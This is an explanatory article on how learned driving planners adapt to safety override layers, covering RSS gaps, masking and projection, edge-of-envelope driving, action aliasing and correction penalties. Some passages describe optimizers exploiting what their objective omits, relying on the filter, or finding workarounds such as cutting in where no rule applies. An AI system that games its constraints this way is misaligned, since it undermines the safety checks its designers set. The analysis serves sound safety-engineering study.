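# How learned driving planners adapt to a safety override layer

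## The planner, the override layer and the training loop

A learned driving planner is software trained on data, instead of programmed with hand-written rules, to decide how an automated vehicle should move over the next moments. Nobody can fully predict what it will do in a new situation, so many developers put an override layer between the planner and the vehicle's controls. This layer checks every planned movement against fixed safety limits and rejects or changes the ones that break them. Researchers also call it a safety filter, a shield, a safeguard or a fallback layer.

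The override layer is meant to protect the vehicle, but it can also change the planner. A planner that trains behind one may come to rely on it, drive at the limit of what it permits, trigger abrupt corrections, or learn to avoid them. The outcome depends a lot on what the layer does with a bad proposal and whether it was already in place while the planner was learning.

### What the planner outputs and how it learns

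Some planners turn raw sensor data straight into control commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, two early neural-network drivers. Other planners output a trajectory, a path for the next few seconds with a time attached to each point, and a simpler controller follows it. The planner in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) does something in between, outputting a target speed and steering angle ten times per second. The proposed action is the planner's output, in any of these forms.

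According to *DriveMLP* (2026), imitation learning is the dominant way to train planners because it scales well to large collections of recorded human driving. Engineers split the recordings into pairs of a state (the situation) and an action (what the driver did), then adjust the network until its output for each state is close to the driver's action. In the notation of *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), the goal is a policy π* that maps states to actions and closely mimics the expert's policy π_E.

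Recordings of competent drivers mostly contain the states those drivers get into. A small error can carry the vehicle into a state with few recorded examples, where the next error is likely to be larger. Xu, Cui and colleagues list this problem, known as covariate shift, alongside the cost of expert data and the scarcity of dangerous events. More important for adaptation, plain imitation only compares the planner's output with a log. No vehicle, real or simulated, executes that output during training.

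Reinforcement learning closes this gap. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the expert demonstrates the task in imitation learning, but in reinforcement learning judges the learner's own actions through rewards. The state s is the situation at one moment, such as the vehicle's speed and position, the road and the other cars. The policy π is the rule the planner uses to choose an action a, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each option. After each action, the state changes and the planner receives a reward r, a single number. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee reward the planner for progressing along the route and reaching its end, and subtract points for collisions and deadlocks.

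Training then changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting less:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee use γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so a collision penalty ten seconds away carries about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected return from a given state, and use it to assess whether an action turned out better or worse than usual. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. This distinction becomes harder to apply once a second component changes the actions.

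The two methods can be combined. *DriveMLP* trains a small network by standard reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The reward depends on how far the planner strays from the recorded driver's trajectory.

### One control step

Training alone does not make a planner safe everywhere. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee trained policies in simulation, each on a map of either a roundabout or an intersection in Aachen, then tested each policy on both maps. Without an override layer, the policies from their most successful training method collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other.

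At each control step, the planner reads the state and proposes an action. The safety layer then evaluates a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the layer can verify that the action is safe in that state and 0 if it cannot. When φ is 1, the vehicle executes the proposed action unchanged. When φ is 0, the layer substitutes another action. The vehicle and surrounding traffic then move to the next state, and during training, the planner receives a reward. Only the executed action affects that next state. An override is any step at which the layer replaces the proposed action with a different one. The override rate is the share of steps that are overrides, or the number of overrides per mile or hour.

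*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the check. The layer deliberately overestimates the set of states that could follow the action, and passes the action only if every one of those states is safe and leaves a safe way to continue. It will therefore sometimes reject a harmless action but will never pass a dangerous one. This guarantee holds only if the layer's model covers everything the real vehicle and traffic can do, which is a lot to assume on a public road. The states and actions that the layer permits form the safety envelope, and the margin is the distance between what the vehicle does and the limit of the envelope.

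### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues sort layers by how they deal with unsafe actions.

**Masking** acts before the planner chooses. The layer works out which actions are safe and lets the planner pick only from those. If the planner chooses from a short list of manoeuvres, the layer sets the probability of each unsafe one to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a policy gives 0.5 to changing lanes, 0.3 to braking and 0.2 to keeping the lane, and the lane change is unsafe. The masked policy brakes with probability 0.6 and keeps the lane with probability 0.4. Because a masked planner can't propose an unsafe action, its override rate is zero however badly it would drive without the mask.

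**Replacement** swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it. The substitute can be chosen at random from the safe actions or, more plausibly for a car, can be a fail-safe manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Krasowski and colleagues note that in fast, complex scenes there may be no time to compute the whole set of safe actions, which leaves a fail-safe manoeuvre as the only feasible substitute.

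**Projection** selects the safe action closest to the proposal, which is the action â that minimizes dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1. Many projection layers express the constraint through a control barrier function, which is a function of the state. The layer limits this function's rate of change so that the vehicle never leaves the safe set.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists seven driving works that use replacement, six that use masking and five that use projection. Some layers combine these methods. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee built one that searches for the closest safe control, checks the candidate exactly, and falls back to braking along the route if no candidate passes.

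### A worked envelope: the RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an example of a safety envelope, defined by formulas for safe distances and required responses. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that absolute safety is impossible, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about everyone else.

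For one car following another, the worst reasonable case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car keeps accelerating until it reacts, and only then brakes, less hard. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and the front car;
- ρ, the response time of the rear car;
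- a, the strongest acceleration of the rear car during that time;
- b_min, the braking that the rear car is sure to apply afterwards;
- b_max, the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 31 m in the response second and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs another 32²/8 = 128 m to stop. The front car stops within 30²/16, or about 56 m. The required gap is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 m, equal to 3.4 seconds of driving at 30 m/s. More than half of this gap comes from assuming that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one.

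These values are a matter of choice. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes the same three acceleration figures from a calibration on naturalistic driving data, but with a response time of 0.3 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, because the values express what one driver may assume about another.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make the RSS "proper response", which is to start braking at b_min or harder within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. Hasuo shows how RSS fits an existing design, the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives while the RSS condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, a decision module hands control to a simple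 controller, which carries out the proper response. The safety proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. Hasuo concedes that coverage is limited, because each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and the planner has no such safeguard where no rule applies.

In an illustrative case, both cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 103 m, 25 cm more than the exact requirement of 102.75 m. The planner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. The layer permits only actions after which the gap still meets the formula, assuming the front car holds its speed. The proposal fails because the required gap at 30.1 m/s is about 103.65 m, and the actual gap would be just under 103 m. A replacement layer brakes at 4 m/s² instead. A projection layer cuts the acceleration to about 0.28 m/s², the most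 the formula allows. If the planner had to choose from −4, −2, 0, +1 and +2 m/s², a masking layer would have removed +1 and +2 before it chose. With the same envelope and proposal, passengers would feel the replacement but probably not the projection.

### After training or during it

Engineers can attach an override layer to a finished planner. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) lists this as one advantage of safety filters, which work with any policy and require no retraining. But a planner whose parameters no longer change cannot adapt to the layer. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee note that a filter alone does not change the policy, so a policy that relies on it keeps proposing unsafe actions.

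Their own experiments use the same filter in both arrangements. They first attached it to ten deliberately unsafe policies, taken from an early stage of training, and ran them without further training. The filter prevented every collision. In that arrangement the policy affects only efficiency, meaning how often the filter steps in, how often vehicles fall back to braking and how quickly they arrive. Later the researchers put the filter inside the training loop while the policies learned a new map. The simulator carried out the filtered action, but the learning algorithm recorded the planner's own proposal, so it treated the filter's effects as part of the environment.

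Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides the options a little more finely:

| Pattern | What happens in training | Bista's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only at deployment | The planner trains without the layer | Simple, but the planner may never internalize safety |
| Filter during training | The layer corrects actions as the planner practises | Safer exploration, but the planner may rely on the filter |
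| Filter-aware learning | Corrections or margins also enter the learning objective | The planner learns to propose safe actions itself |

Adaptation in the strict sense can occur only in the last two rows. The following examples come from outside driving. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner moves through small grid worlds and receives the shield as a yes-or-no mask at every training step. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) pairs robot policies with the same filter in training and in use, and the policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. However, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* notes that the safety guarantee covers the filtered action, not the policy without the filter, so the layer has to stay.

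A planner can also adapt to the layer indirectly, through its engineers. When they study the log of overrides, adjust the reward or the training data, and then retrain, they are fitting the planner to the layer, even if the layer never runs during training. This can happen under pure imitation too, where the training algorithm itself cannot interact with the layer.

### What companies disclose

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes a pairing of this kind. In its December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a generative model produces trajectories and a separate onboard validation layer verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a proposal breaks a limit or risks a collision.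 Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and names reinforcement learning among its techniques, so the layer's envelope probably can't be written as a one-line formula, as the RSS distance can. It is also unclear how separate the two parts are. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the December post the company's foundation model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them.

Waymo reports that its planner learns from driving data and by reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo does not disclose in either post whether the validation layer runs inside that simulation. The company also feeds logs from its fully autonomous driving back into training, and that mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage. If those logs include moments when the layer changed the trajectory, the planner may be learning from corrected driving. Waymo does not explain how it treats such moments.

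NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Ali Kani, the company's vice president of automotive, describes an end-to-end AI system running in parallel with a classical (conventionally engineered) safety stack. According to NVIDIA's January 2026 announcement, the AI system handles the core driving, while the classical stack provides redundancy and guardrails. The product is Level 2 driver assistance, so a human must supervise it throughout and can also override it. Turing Post notes that NVIDIA uses the name Halos both for its whole safety programme and for the classical guardrails alone.

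NVIDIA's models learn from data that captures human driving across millions of situations, which suggests they are trained by imitation. NVIDIA does not disclose in either text whether the AI system ever trains with the classical stack in the loop, or whether that stack replaces a bad proposal or only modifies it. Adaptation to the layer is therefore possible but undocumented at both companies. The measurements of it come from researchers who can switch a layer on and off.

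## Why optimized planners drive at the edge of the envelope

A safety envelope rules out some actions, and the reward ranks the rest. If the reward depends almost entirely on progress, the best permitted action is usually right beside the limit, because a more cautious one makes less progress and gets no reward for the extra margin. So a planner can end up at the smallest margin allowed even if nothing went wrong in its training.

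### A following gap with a minimum

The numbers in this example are an illustration, picked for easy arithmetic. A planner follows another car and has to settle on a gap of g metres. Training minimizes the cost

f(g) = g + 900/g

In the total penalty g + 900/g, where g is the gap in metres, the first term penalizes hanging back and the second penalizes being close. The second term grows quickly as the gap shrinks. The slope of the total, 1 − 900/g², is zero at g = 30, so 30 m is the planner's optimum without an override layer.

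A layer that enforces a minimum gap m turns the task into a constrained optimization problem: minimize f(g) subject to g ≥ m. If m is 20 m, the planner can stay at 30 m and the layer has no effect. If m is 60 m, every permitted gap is longer than 30 m, and in that range each extra metre raises the cost, so the planner settles at exactly 60 m. Mathematicians call a constraint active when the solution lies on the limit, as in the second case, and slack when it does not, as in the first.

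The multiplier λ measures how hard an active constraint presses. At the solution,

f′(g) = λ, with λ ≥ 0 and λ(g − m) = 0

The last condition means that either the gap equals the minimum or the multiplier is zero. At 60 m the multiplier is 1 − 900/3600 = 0.75, so increasing the minimum gap by one metre raises the planner's cost by about 0.75.

| Minimum gap (m) | Planner's gap (m) | Cost | Multiplier |
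|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 62.5 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 60 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 61 | 61 | 75.75 | 0.76 |

Above 30 m, every change in the limit moves the gap one for one. Below 30 m, it changes nothing.

Hand-designed controllers show this pattern too. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) describes a cruise controller that solves a small optimization problem at every step. Its desired speed of 22 m/s is a soft constraint, which it can miss at a penalty. Its hard constraint is a headway (the gap to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed) of at least 1.8 seconds. In simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car doing 10 m/s. It reaches the desired speed while it has room, then later settles to the lead car's speed. Behind a slow car, it can settle only at a headway of 1.8 seconds, because any longer headway would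 let it speed up again. In a similar run in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024), with a target of 24 m/s and a lead car at 14 m/s, the car accelerates for five seconds, then brakes, and holds steady at the lead car's speed after about 15 seconds.

The table also shows that a planner can be expected to drive at the edge of the envelope only where the gap with the highest reward is shorter than the gap the layer enforces. Predicting what a planner will do therefore requires knowing both the reward and the envelope.

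Some designs deliberately reward driving at the safety limit. In *SECRM-2D*, Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a driving controller under a hard rule that the car must always be able to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly. They compute the highest safe speed at each moment from this rule, and the reward penalizes any deviation from that speed or the speed limit, whichever is lower. They note that, when following another car, driving at the highest safe speed is the same as driving at the lowest safe headway. They derive a formula for the gap at which a line of such cars settles and report that simulations confirm it.

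Under their stopping rule, if all cars travel at the same speed v and brake equally hard, the minimum gap is v·r + ε, where r is the reaction time and ε is the space left after both cars have stopped. With the values that Shi and colleagues call typical, r = 0.1 seconds and ε = 2 m, cars at 30 m/s would follow each other at 5 m. The RSS example required 103 m at the same speed. Nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about reaction and braking, and a planner with this kind of reward would settle at whichever distance was the minimum.

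### What keeps a planner inside the limit

Putting the margin into the reward is the most direct way to keep a planner off the limit. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends combining a penalty for collisions with a continuous term for risky driving, based on headway or time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles hold their speed). In the illustration, this means raising the weight above 900. The planner's preferred gap in metres is the square root of the weight, so doubling the gap takes four times the weight. A weight of 4,900 gives a preferred gap of 70 m, so a 60 m limit has no effect.

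The shape of the penalty term matters as much as its size. One baseline in *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), a study of rewards for connected vehicles, uses a clipped linear penalty, which is zero above a threshold distance and grows as the distance falls below it. Suppose the reward for the planner with the 60 m limit also subtracts a fixed amount for every metre by which its gap falls short of 80 m. At 0.5 per metre, the penalty is too weak to move the planner from 60 m. At 1 per metre, the planner moves to exactly 80 m. A strong clipped penalty therefore creates a new edge at a larger distance, and the planner drives at that edge instead.

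A reward that peaks at a desired gap avoids driving at the edge of the envelope. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) defines a desired gap that grows with speed and shapes the reward as a log-normal curve around it. The curve is scaled so that the reward at the desired gap is the maximum of +1 at any speed, and it falls if the planner drives closer or farther back. As long as the desired gap is longer than the minimum, the safety layer rarely has to intervene in steady traffic.

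Comfort terms are a less reliable protection against short gaps. Shi and colleagues penalize the square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Behind a car that holds its speed, the ride is as smooth with a 5 m gap as with a 50 m gap. The penalty favours a longer gap only when the leader's speed varies, because a close follower must then react more sharply.

A planner trained to imitate human drivers adopts their habits instead of being pushed towards the limit, so it stays off the limit only if the limit is looser than human driving. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bases a reward on those habits. It fits a log-normal curve to the headways in 1,341 car-following events from NGSIM, a public collection of recorded US traffic, and uses the height of the curve as the reward for headway. The reward is highest at a headway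 of about 1.3 seconds. The paper notes that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers for less than 0.9. According to the fitted curve, about 65% of headways are below 1.8 seconds and about 11% are below 0.9. A layer that enforced the German recommendation would therefore constrain a planner with these habits most of the time, while one set at the fine threshold would rarely act.

Uncertainty about other road users can also create a margin. In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021), only the reward's safety term depends on relative speed, and it applies only when the car is closing in fast. Yet the trained model also responds to small differences in speed. According to the paper, an early response can prevent a critical situation later, within the period over which the model looks ahead.

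A planner has a reason to keep such a buffer only if reaching the limit lowers its score. Suppose the gap in the illustration varies uniformly within 5 m of the planner's target. The gap is too short half the time with a target of 60 m, and never with a target of 65 m. Each extra metre lowers the score by about 0.75 and the chance of an override by ten percentage points, so the buffer is worthwhile if an override lowers the score by more than about 8. If overrides don't affect the score, the buffer isn't worthwhile, and the planner may even do better with a target below the 60 m limit.

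Engineers can build the uncertainty into the safety layer instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2022) does this with barrier functions that account for errors in the model of the car. This moves the limit farther from danger, but the planner can still settle at the new limit.

### The general argument, and how far it applies to driving

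In work on optimization in general, none of it about driving, researchers have claimed more broadly that optimizers push against fixed constraints and exploit whatever the objective leaves out. A familiar version is Goodhart's law, which Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, summarizes as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people care about, such as the revenue, quality and diversity of a video feed. An AI system optimizes a proxy, a simplified objective that includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and all of them draw on shared resources, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The paper's first theorem holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes. If optimization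 settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This applies almost directly to the following gap. If the reward includes progress but not the margin, and the envelope sets the minimum margin, the theorem predicts that the planner will drive exactly at the limit. In the illustration, leaving the margin out of the reward means deleting the term 900/g. The cost is then just g, the multiplier is 1, and the planner keeps exactly the minimum gap, whatever value engineers set.

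Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the theorem does not show this outcome is bad. Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing a proxy pushes true utility below any chosen level, but only if some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. Neth argues that this requirement greatly limits the result. In his example, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Because neither x nor y can fall below zero, maximizing x ends at a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss for a system that started at x = y = 3 and a small gain for one that started at x = y = 2.

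An override layer is a lower bound of this kind, chosen by its designers, so whether driving at the limit does harm depends on where they set it. With the RSS parameters used earlier, a planner at the limit keeps a headway of 3.4 seconds at motorway speed, far more than the 1.3 seconds typical of the recorded human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted RSS to permit agile driving, arguing that overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic. If the envelope is well placed, a planner at its edge is driving in a way the designers meant to allow.

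The argument is weaker for steady car following, where a smaller margin brings little extra progress. Closing from 60 m to 30 m gains the car 30 m once, equal to one second of driving at 30 m/s, and afterwards it travels at the leader's speed either way. If a planner earns one point per metre, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the manoeuvre is worth at most 30 points. An extra penalty for closeness of 0.3 per step adds up to the same amount over the discounted future, so even a mild penalty can keep the planner back. The pressure towards the limit is probably stronger at a merge or junction, where accepting a smaller gap can avoid a long wait, but most of the experiments below concern car following.

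The envelope also sets no minimum for quantities it leaves out. For example, the RSS formula for the gap ahead has no term for the comfort of the driver behind. If the reward has none either, a planner may learn to approach the car ahead quickly and brake late, which keeps the required gap but is unpleasant for that driver.

The third argument, about banning behaviours one at a time, comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. If a system's best option is X and designers add a penalty that excludes X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. According to the article, this requires that the system search for whatever meets its objective, that the domain be too rich for designers to describe every similar option, and that the designers lack a complete definition of what they value. The article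 compares this to people who respond to a ban on a profitable practice by switching to a close variant that is technically legal.

When a planner can adjust only its following gap, the nearest unblocked option is the limit itself, which engineers can anticipate. Lane changes add more options. *SECRM-2D* rewards the car for moving to a neighbouring lane where the highest safe speed is greater, so a tight limit in one lane encourages it to change lanes. The designers wanted the car to do this and had written a safety rule for it. Unintended workarounds are a greater risk with an envelope like RSS, where, as Hasuo concedes, each scenario needs its own rule. If engineers have written a rule for following but not for cutting in, a planner prevented from tailgating could learn to cut in instead.

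### Measured gaps and headways

In the experiment closest to the illustration, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023, *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*) trained a cruise controller for a simulated truck behind a barrier-function filter that enforces a minimum distance z₀. When a vehicle is in sensor range, one term of the reward rises as the gap shrinks and is highest at zero distance. Unlike a reward for speed, this term rewards closeness at every step. The other terms cover fuel use, smooth torque, gear changes and speeding. During training the truck followed "more and more closely" but never came within z₀.

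In tests with a 9-ton truck, the learned planner with a safety filter kept a mean gap of 74 m on the highway and 39 m in urban driving, compared with 95 m and 42 m for a conventional, non-learned controller. A version trained without the filter, but with a penalty of −1 for entering the zone inside z₀ and −10 for a crash, kept almost the same mean gaps, 73 m and 38 m. This is consistent with the idea that the reward and the position of the limit determine the gap, and that how the limit is enforced matters little.

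However, a truck that follows more closely can still be well above the minimum gap, z₀. Hailemichael and colleagues do not publish the value of z₀, but it can't be more than the urban mean of 39 m. If they used the same minimum in both settings, the truck's average gap on the highway was at least 35 m above it. A barrier-function filter also restricts how fast the gap may close, so a planner can be at the edge of the permitted actions while the truck is still far from z₀. With the published settings, the part of the gap above z₀ can shrink by only about 4% per second. This limit probably does not explain the long highway gap, because the version without a filter kept the same distance. More likely, the fuel and smoothness terms or the leader's changing speed held the truck back.

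Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) give a clear example of an idle limit in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. Their reward peaks at a headway of 2 seconds. Their override layer, called safety cages, imposes a minimum level of braking once the headway falls to 1.6 seconds or the time to collision falls to 2.5 seconds. They trained one network with the cages and one without, then drove each for ten simulated hours with the cages switched off.

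Both networks had a mean headway of 2.015 seconds, almost exactly the headway at which the reward peaks and well above the cages' 1.6-second threshold. The minimum headway was 1.69 seconds for the network trained with cages and 1.53 for the other, so only the second went below the threshold. Kuutti and colleagues do not consider this difference significant by itself, since both networks avoided collisions. Measured in metres, the cage-trained network actually came closer, with a smallest gap of 13.4 m compared with 15.3 m for the other. The cages mattered much more during training, when the network without them crashed 30 times and the one with them never did.

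In two further experiments, the reward encourages a distance on the safe side of the limit. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), the planner controls the fourth car in a chain of five. The reward combines fuel efficiency with a penalty for gaps of 3 m or less, and the barrier function enforces a minimum gap of 2 m. Almost all trials without the barrier had collisions, even late in training, while the controller with the barrier stayed safe throughout, even with a learning algorithm that never found a good driving policy. In such a case, the layer may act often because the planner drives badly, not because optimization has brought it to the limit.

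*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021) applies a set-based layer to cruise control. The layer computes in advance which states are safe and which are beyond recovery, then corrects commands that would take the car out of the safe states. Policies trained with and without the layer both tracked their target speed and headway satisfactorily, but only the one with the layer always stayed within the headway limits. Here too, the reward seems to determine the usual headway, while the layer keeps the car from exceeding the limits.

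These results fit the condition from the illustration better than a general rule that planners drive at the edge. Planners stay near the preferred distance when the reward sets one inside the limit. They follow more closely when the reward favors closeness, but the truck experiment doesn't show how near to the minimum they get.

Better evidence would require distributions of the margin, which few papers publish. Most report collisions, violations, or a mean and a minimum. A planner can spend half its time at the limit without the mean showing it, and the minimum may reflect one unusual event. *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) does plot the full distribution of time to collision for each method, but it compares car-following models with one another, not with the limit of an override layer. Such measurements are even rarer for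 RSS. In *eRSS-RAMP*, Lin, Javanmardi and colleagues (2024) mention earlier work that used RSS as a mask during reinforcement learning, but their own planner is hand-written. They also warn that the worst-case RSS distances can make driving over-conservative, and a planner should often reach a limit that is more conservative than its reward.

The most direct test would be to train the same planner several times with different limits and plot its typical gap against the limit. The gap should stay constant while the layer is idle, then rise one for one with the limit. Neither Hailemichael and colleagues nor Kuutti and colleagues varied the limit in this way.

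## What the planner learns from being overridden

Whether an override penalizes the planner depends partly on which action the learning algorithm stores. After each step, the algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When the safety layer has overridden the planner, the stored action could be either the one the planner proposed or the one the layer substituted.

In the RSS example, the planner proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s² and a projection layer cuts it to 0.28 m/s². The simulator then accelerates the car at 0.28 m/s², which determines the next state and the reward. If the algorithm stores these with the original proposal, it attributes the results of 0.28 m/s² to a proposal of 1 m/s². Those results are fairly good, since the car made progress and hit nothing, so the planner learns that proposing too much acceleration works well enough.

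### What to store

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an on-policy algorithm has to store the proposed action, because the layer, not the current policy, chose the executed action of 0.28. An off-policy algorithm can store either action. If it stores the executed one, it learns from the layer's choices as it would from an expert's.

The algorithm can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the layer steps in. For the step above, the combinations work out as follows:

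| Stored action | Penalty | What the algorithm can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed (1) | None | Asking for 1 pays as well as asking for 0.28 |
| Proposed (1) | Yes | Asking for 1 pays less than asking for 0.28 |
| Executed (0.28) | None | What 0.28 leads to, but nothing about 1 |
| Executed (0.28) | Yes | 0.28 looks worse than it is |
| Both | None | 1 and 0.28 pay the same |
| Both | On the proposal only | What 0.28 leads to, and that asking for 1 pays less |

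The fourth row is a mistake because it penalizes the safe action for the unsafe one. The third row is accurate, but it gives the algorithm no data above the limit. If more acceleration has always brought more reward below the limit, a neural network may extend the trend and rate an acceleration of 1 m/s² even higher. The planner would then keep choosing it. The last row avoids both problems, but only off-policy algorithms can use it.

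### Action aliasing

Suppose that in some state the override layer cuts every acceleration above 1 m/s² to exactly 1. Proposals of 1.1 and 5 then move the car identically and earn the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Above the limit, small changes to the proposal don't affect the return, so the planner gets no training signal to lower its proposal from 5 towards 1.

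Random exploration makes this worse. During training, proposals usually scatter around an average. If more acceleration earns more reward, only proposals below the limit of 1 lose reward, so the planner learns to raise the average. This incentive weakens as fewer proposals fall below the limit. By then the average is well above 1, and the layer is correcting almost every proposal.

Aliasing can also hide a better action. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.5, perhaps for comfort, and the planner currently proposes 3. The safety layer changes this to 1, as it would 2.9 or 3.1, so the planner gets the same result from all three and no sign that 0.5 would be better. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated balancing quadrotor (a drone with four rotors). For one fixed state, they trained a critic, a network that estimates the return from each action, and then updated a policy for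 50 steps to increase the critic's estimate. Without a safety layer, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With the layer in the simulator, the policy stopped at an action outside the safe set, and even the corrected action was not the best one.

A planner that controls both steering and acceleration loses less information. Projection moves a proposal straight to the limit, so it removes only the excess in that direction. If the limit concerns acceleration alone, the planner can still learn about steering from a step where the layer corrected its acceleration. At a corner where two limits meet, however, projection maps a wedge of different proposals to the same action.

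Aliasing is often milder in practice than in theory. The estimated return is flat above the limit only if the critic is perfect, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect critic may leave a slope that leads the policy back toward the limit. In their experiments, algorithms that treated the layer as part of the environment converged without difficulty. Aliasing was more harmful in a different training design, where the algorithm computed gradients through the layer.

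### Charging for corrections

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A proposal of 5 is then penalized more than one of 1.1, which gives the algorithm a gradient to follow again. Because the penalty is part of the reward, it also enters the planner's estimates of future return. Markgraf and colleagues note that these estimates carry information about the long-term consequences of unsafe actions. A driving planner could therefore learn to ease off before it reaches a gap at which the layer would have to brake.

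A small illustration shows how the penalty sets the planner's behaviour. The planner proposes an acceleration a, equal to an average m plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The layer cuts anything above 1 down to 1. The reward is the executed acceleration minus λ for each unit of correction:

r = min(a, 1) − λ · max(a − 1, 0)

Let p be the probability of an override. If the planner raises m slightly, it gains one unit of reward per unit of increase on the steps where its proposal is below the limit, and loses λ per unit on the steps where it is above. The two effects balance when

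1 − p = λp, which gives p = 1/(1 + λ)

| Penalty λ | Override probability | Best average proposal m | Average executed acceleration if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | As high as possible | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 10% | 1 − 1.28σ | 0.87 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 − 2.33σ | 0.77 |

The size of the noise does not appear in the formula for p. A noisier planner stays further back from the limit, and the layer corrects it just as often. At least in this simple setting, the choice of λ therefore determines the override rate. A planner with a 1% override rate may be no better at judging traffic than one with a 10% rate. It may just have trained with a larger penalty for corrections.

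An override rate that looks low can still mean frequent overrides. At ten steps per second, with independent noise on each step, a 1% rate means one override every ten seconds. Cutting that to one per hour would require a λ of about 36,000, although the planner would only need to stay about 4σ below the limit. Reducing the noise is a more practical way to limit the corrections, because it makes each one smaller.

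But the noise is also the only reason this planner keeps a margin below the limit. With σ = 0, the best proposal is exactly 1 for any positive λ, because a lower one gives up acceleration and a higher one incurs the penalty. The layer never overrides such a planner, but the planner has no margin, so it would exceed the limit if the limit dropped slightly or the car responded a little more strongly than expected.

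Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue theoretically that an optimal policy trained behind a filter with a correction penalty never proposes an action that the filter would correct. In the illustration, this is true only without noise. They add that in practice the policy's behaviour depends on the penalty weight, and its proposals are not guaranteed to be safe.

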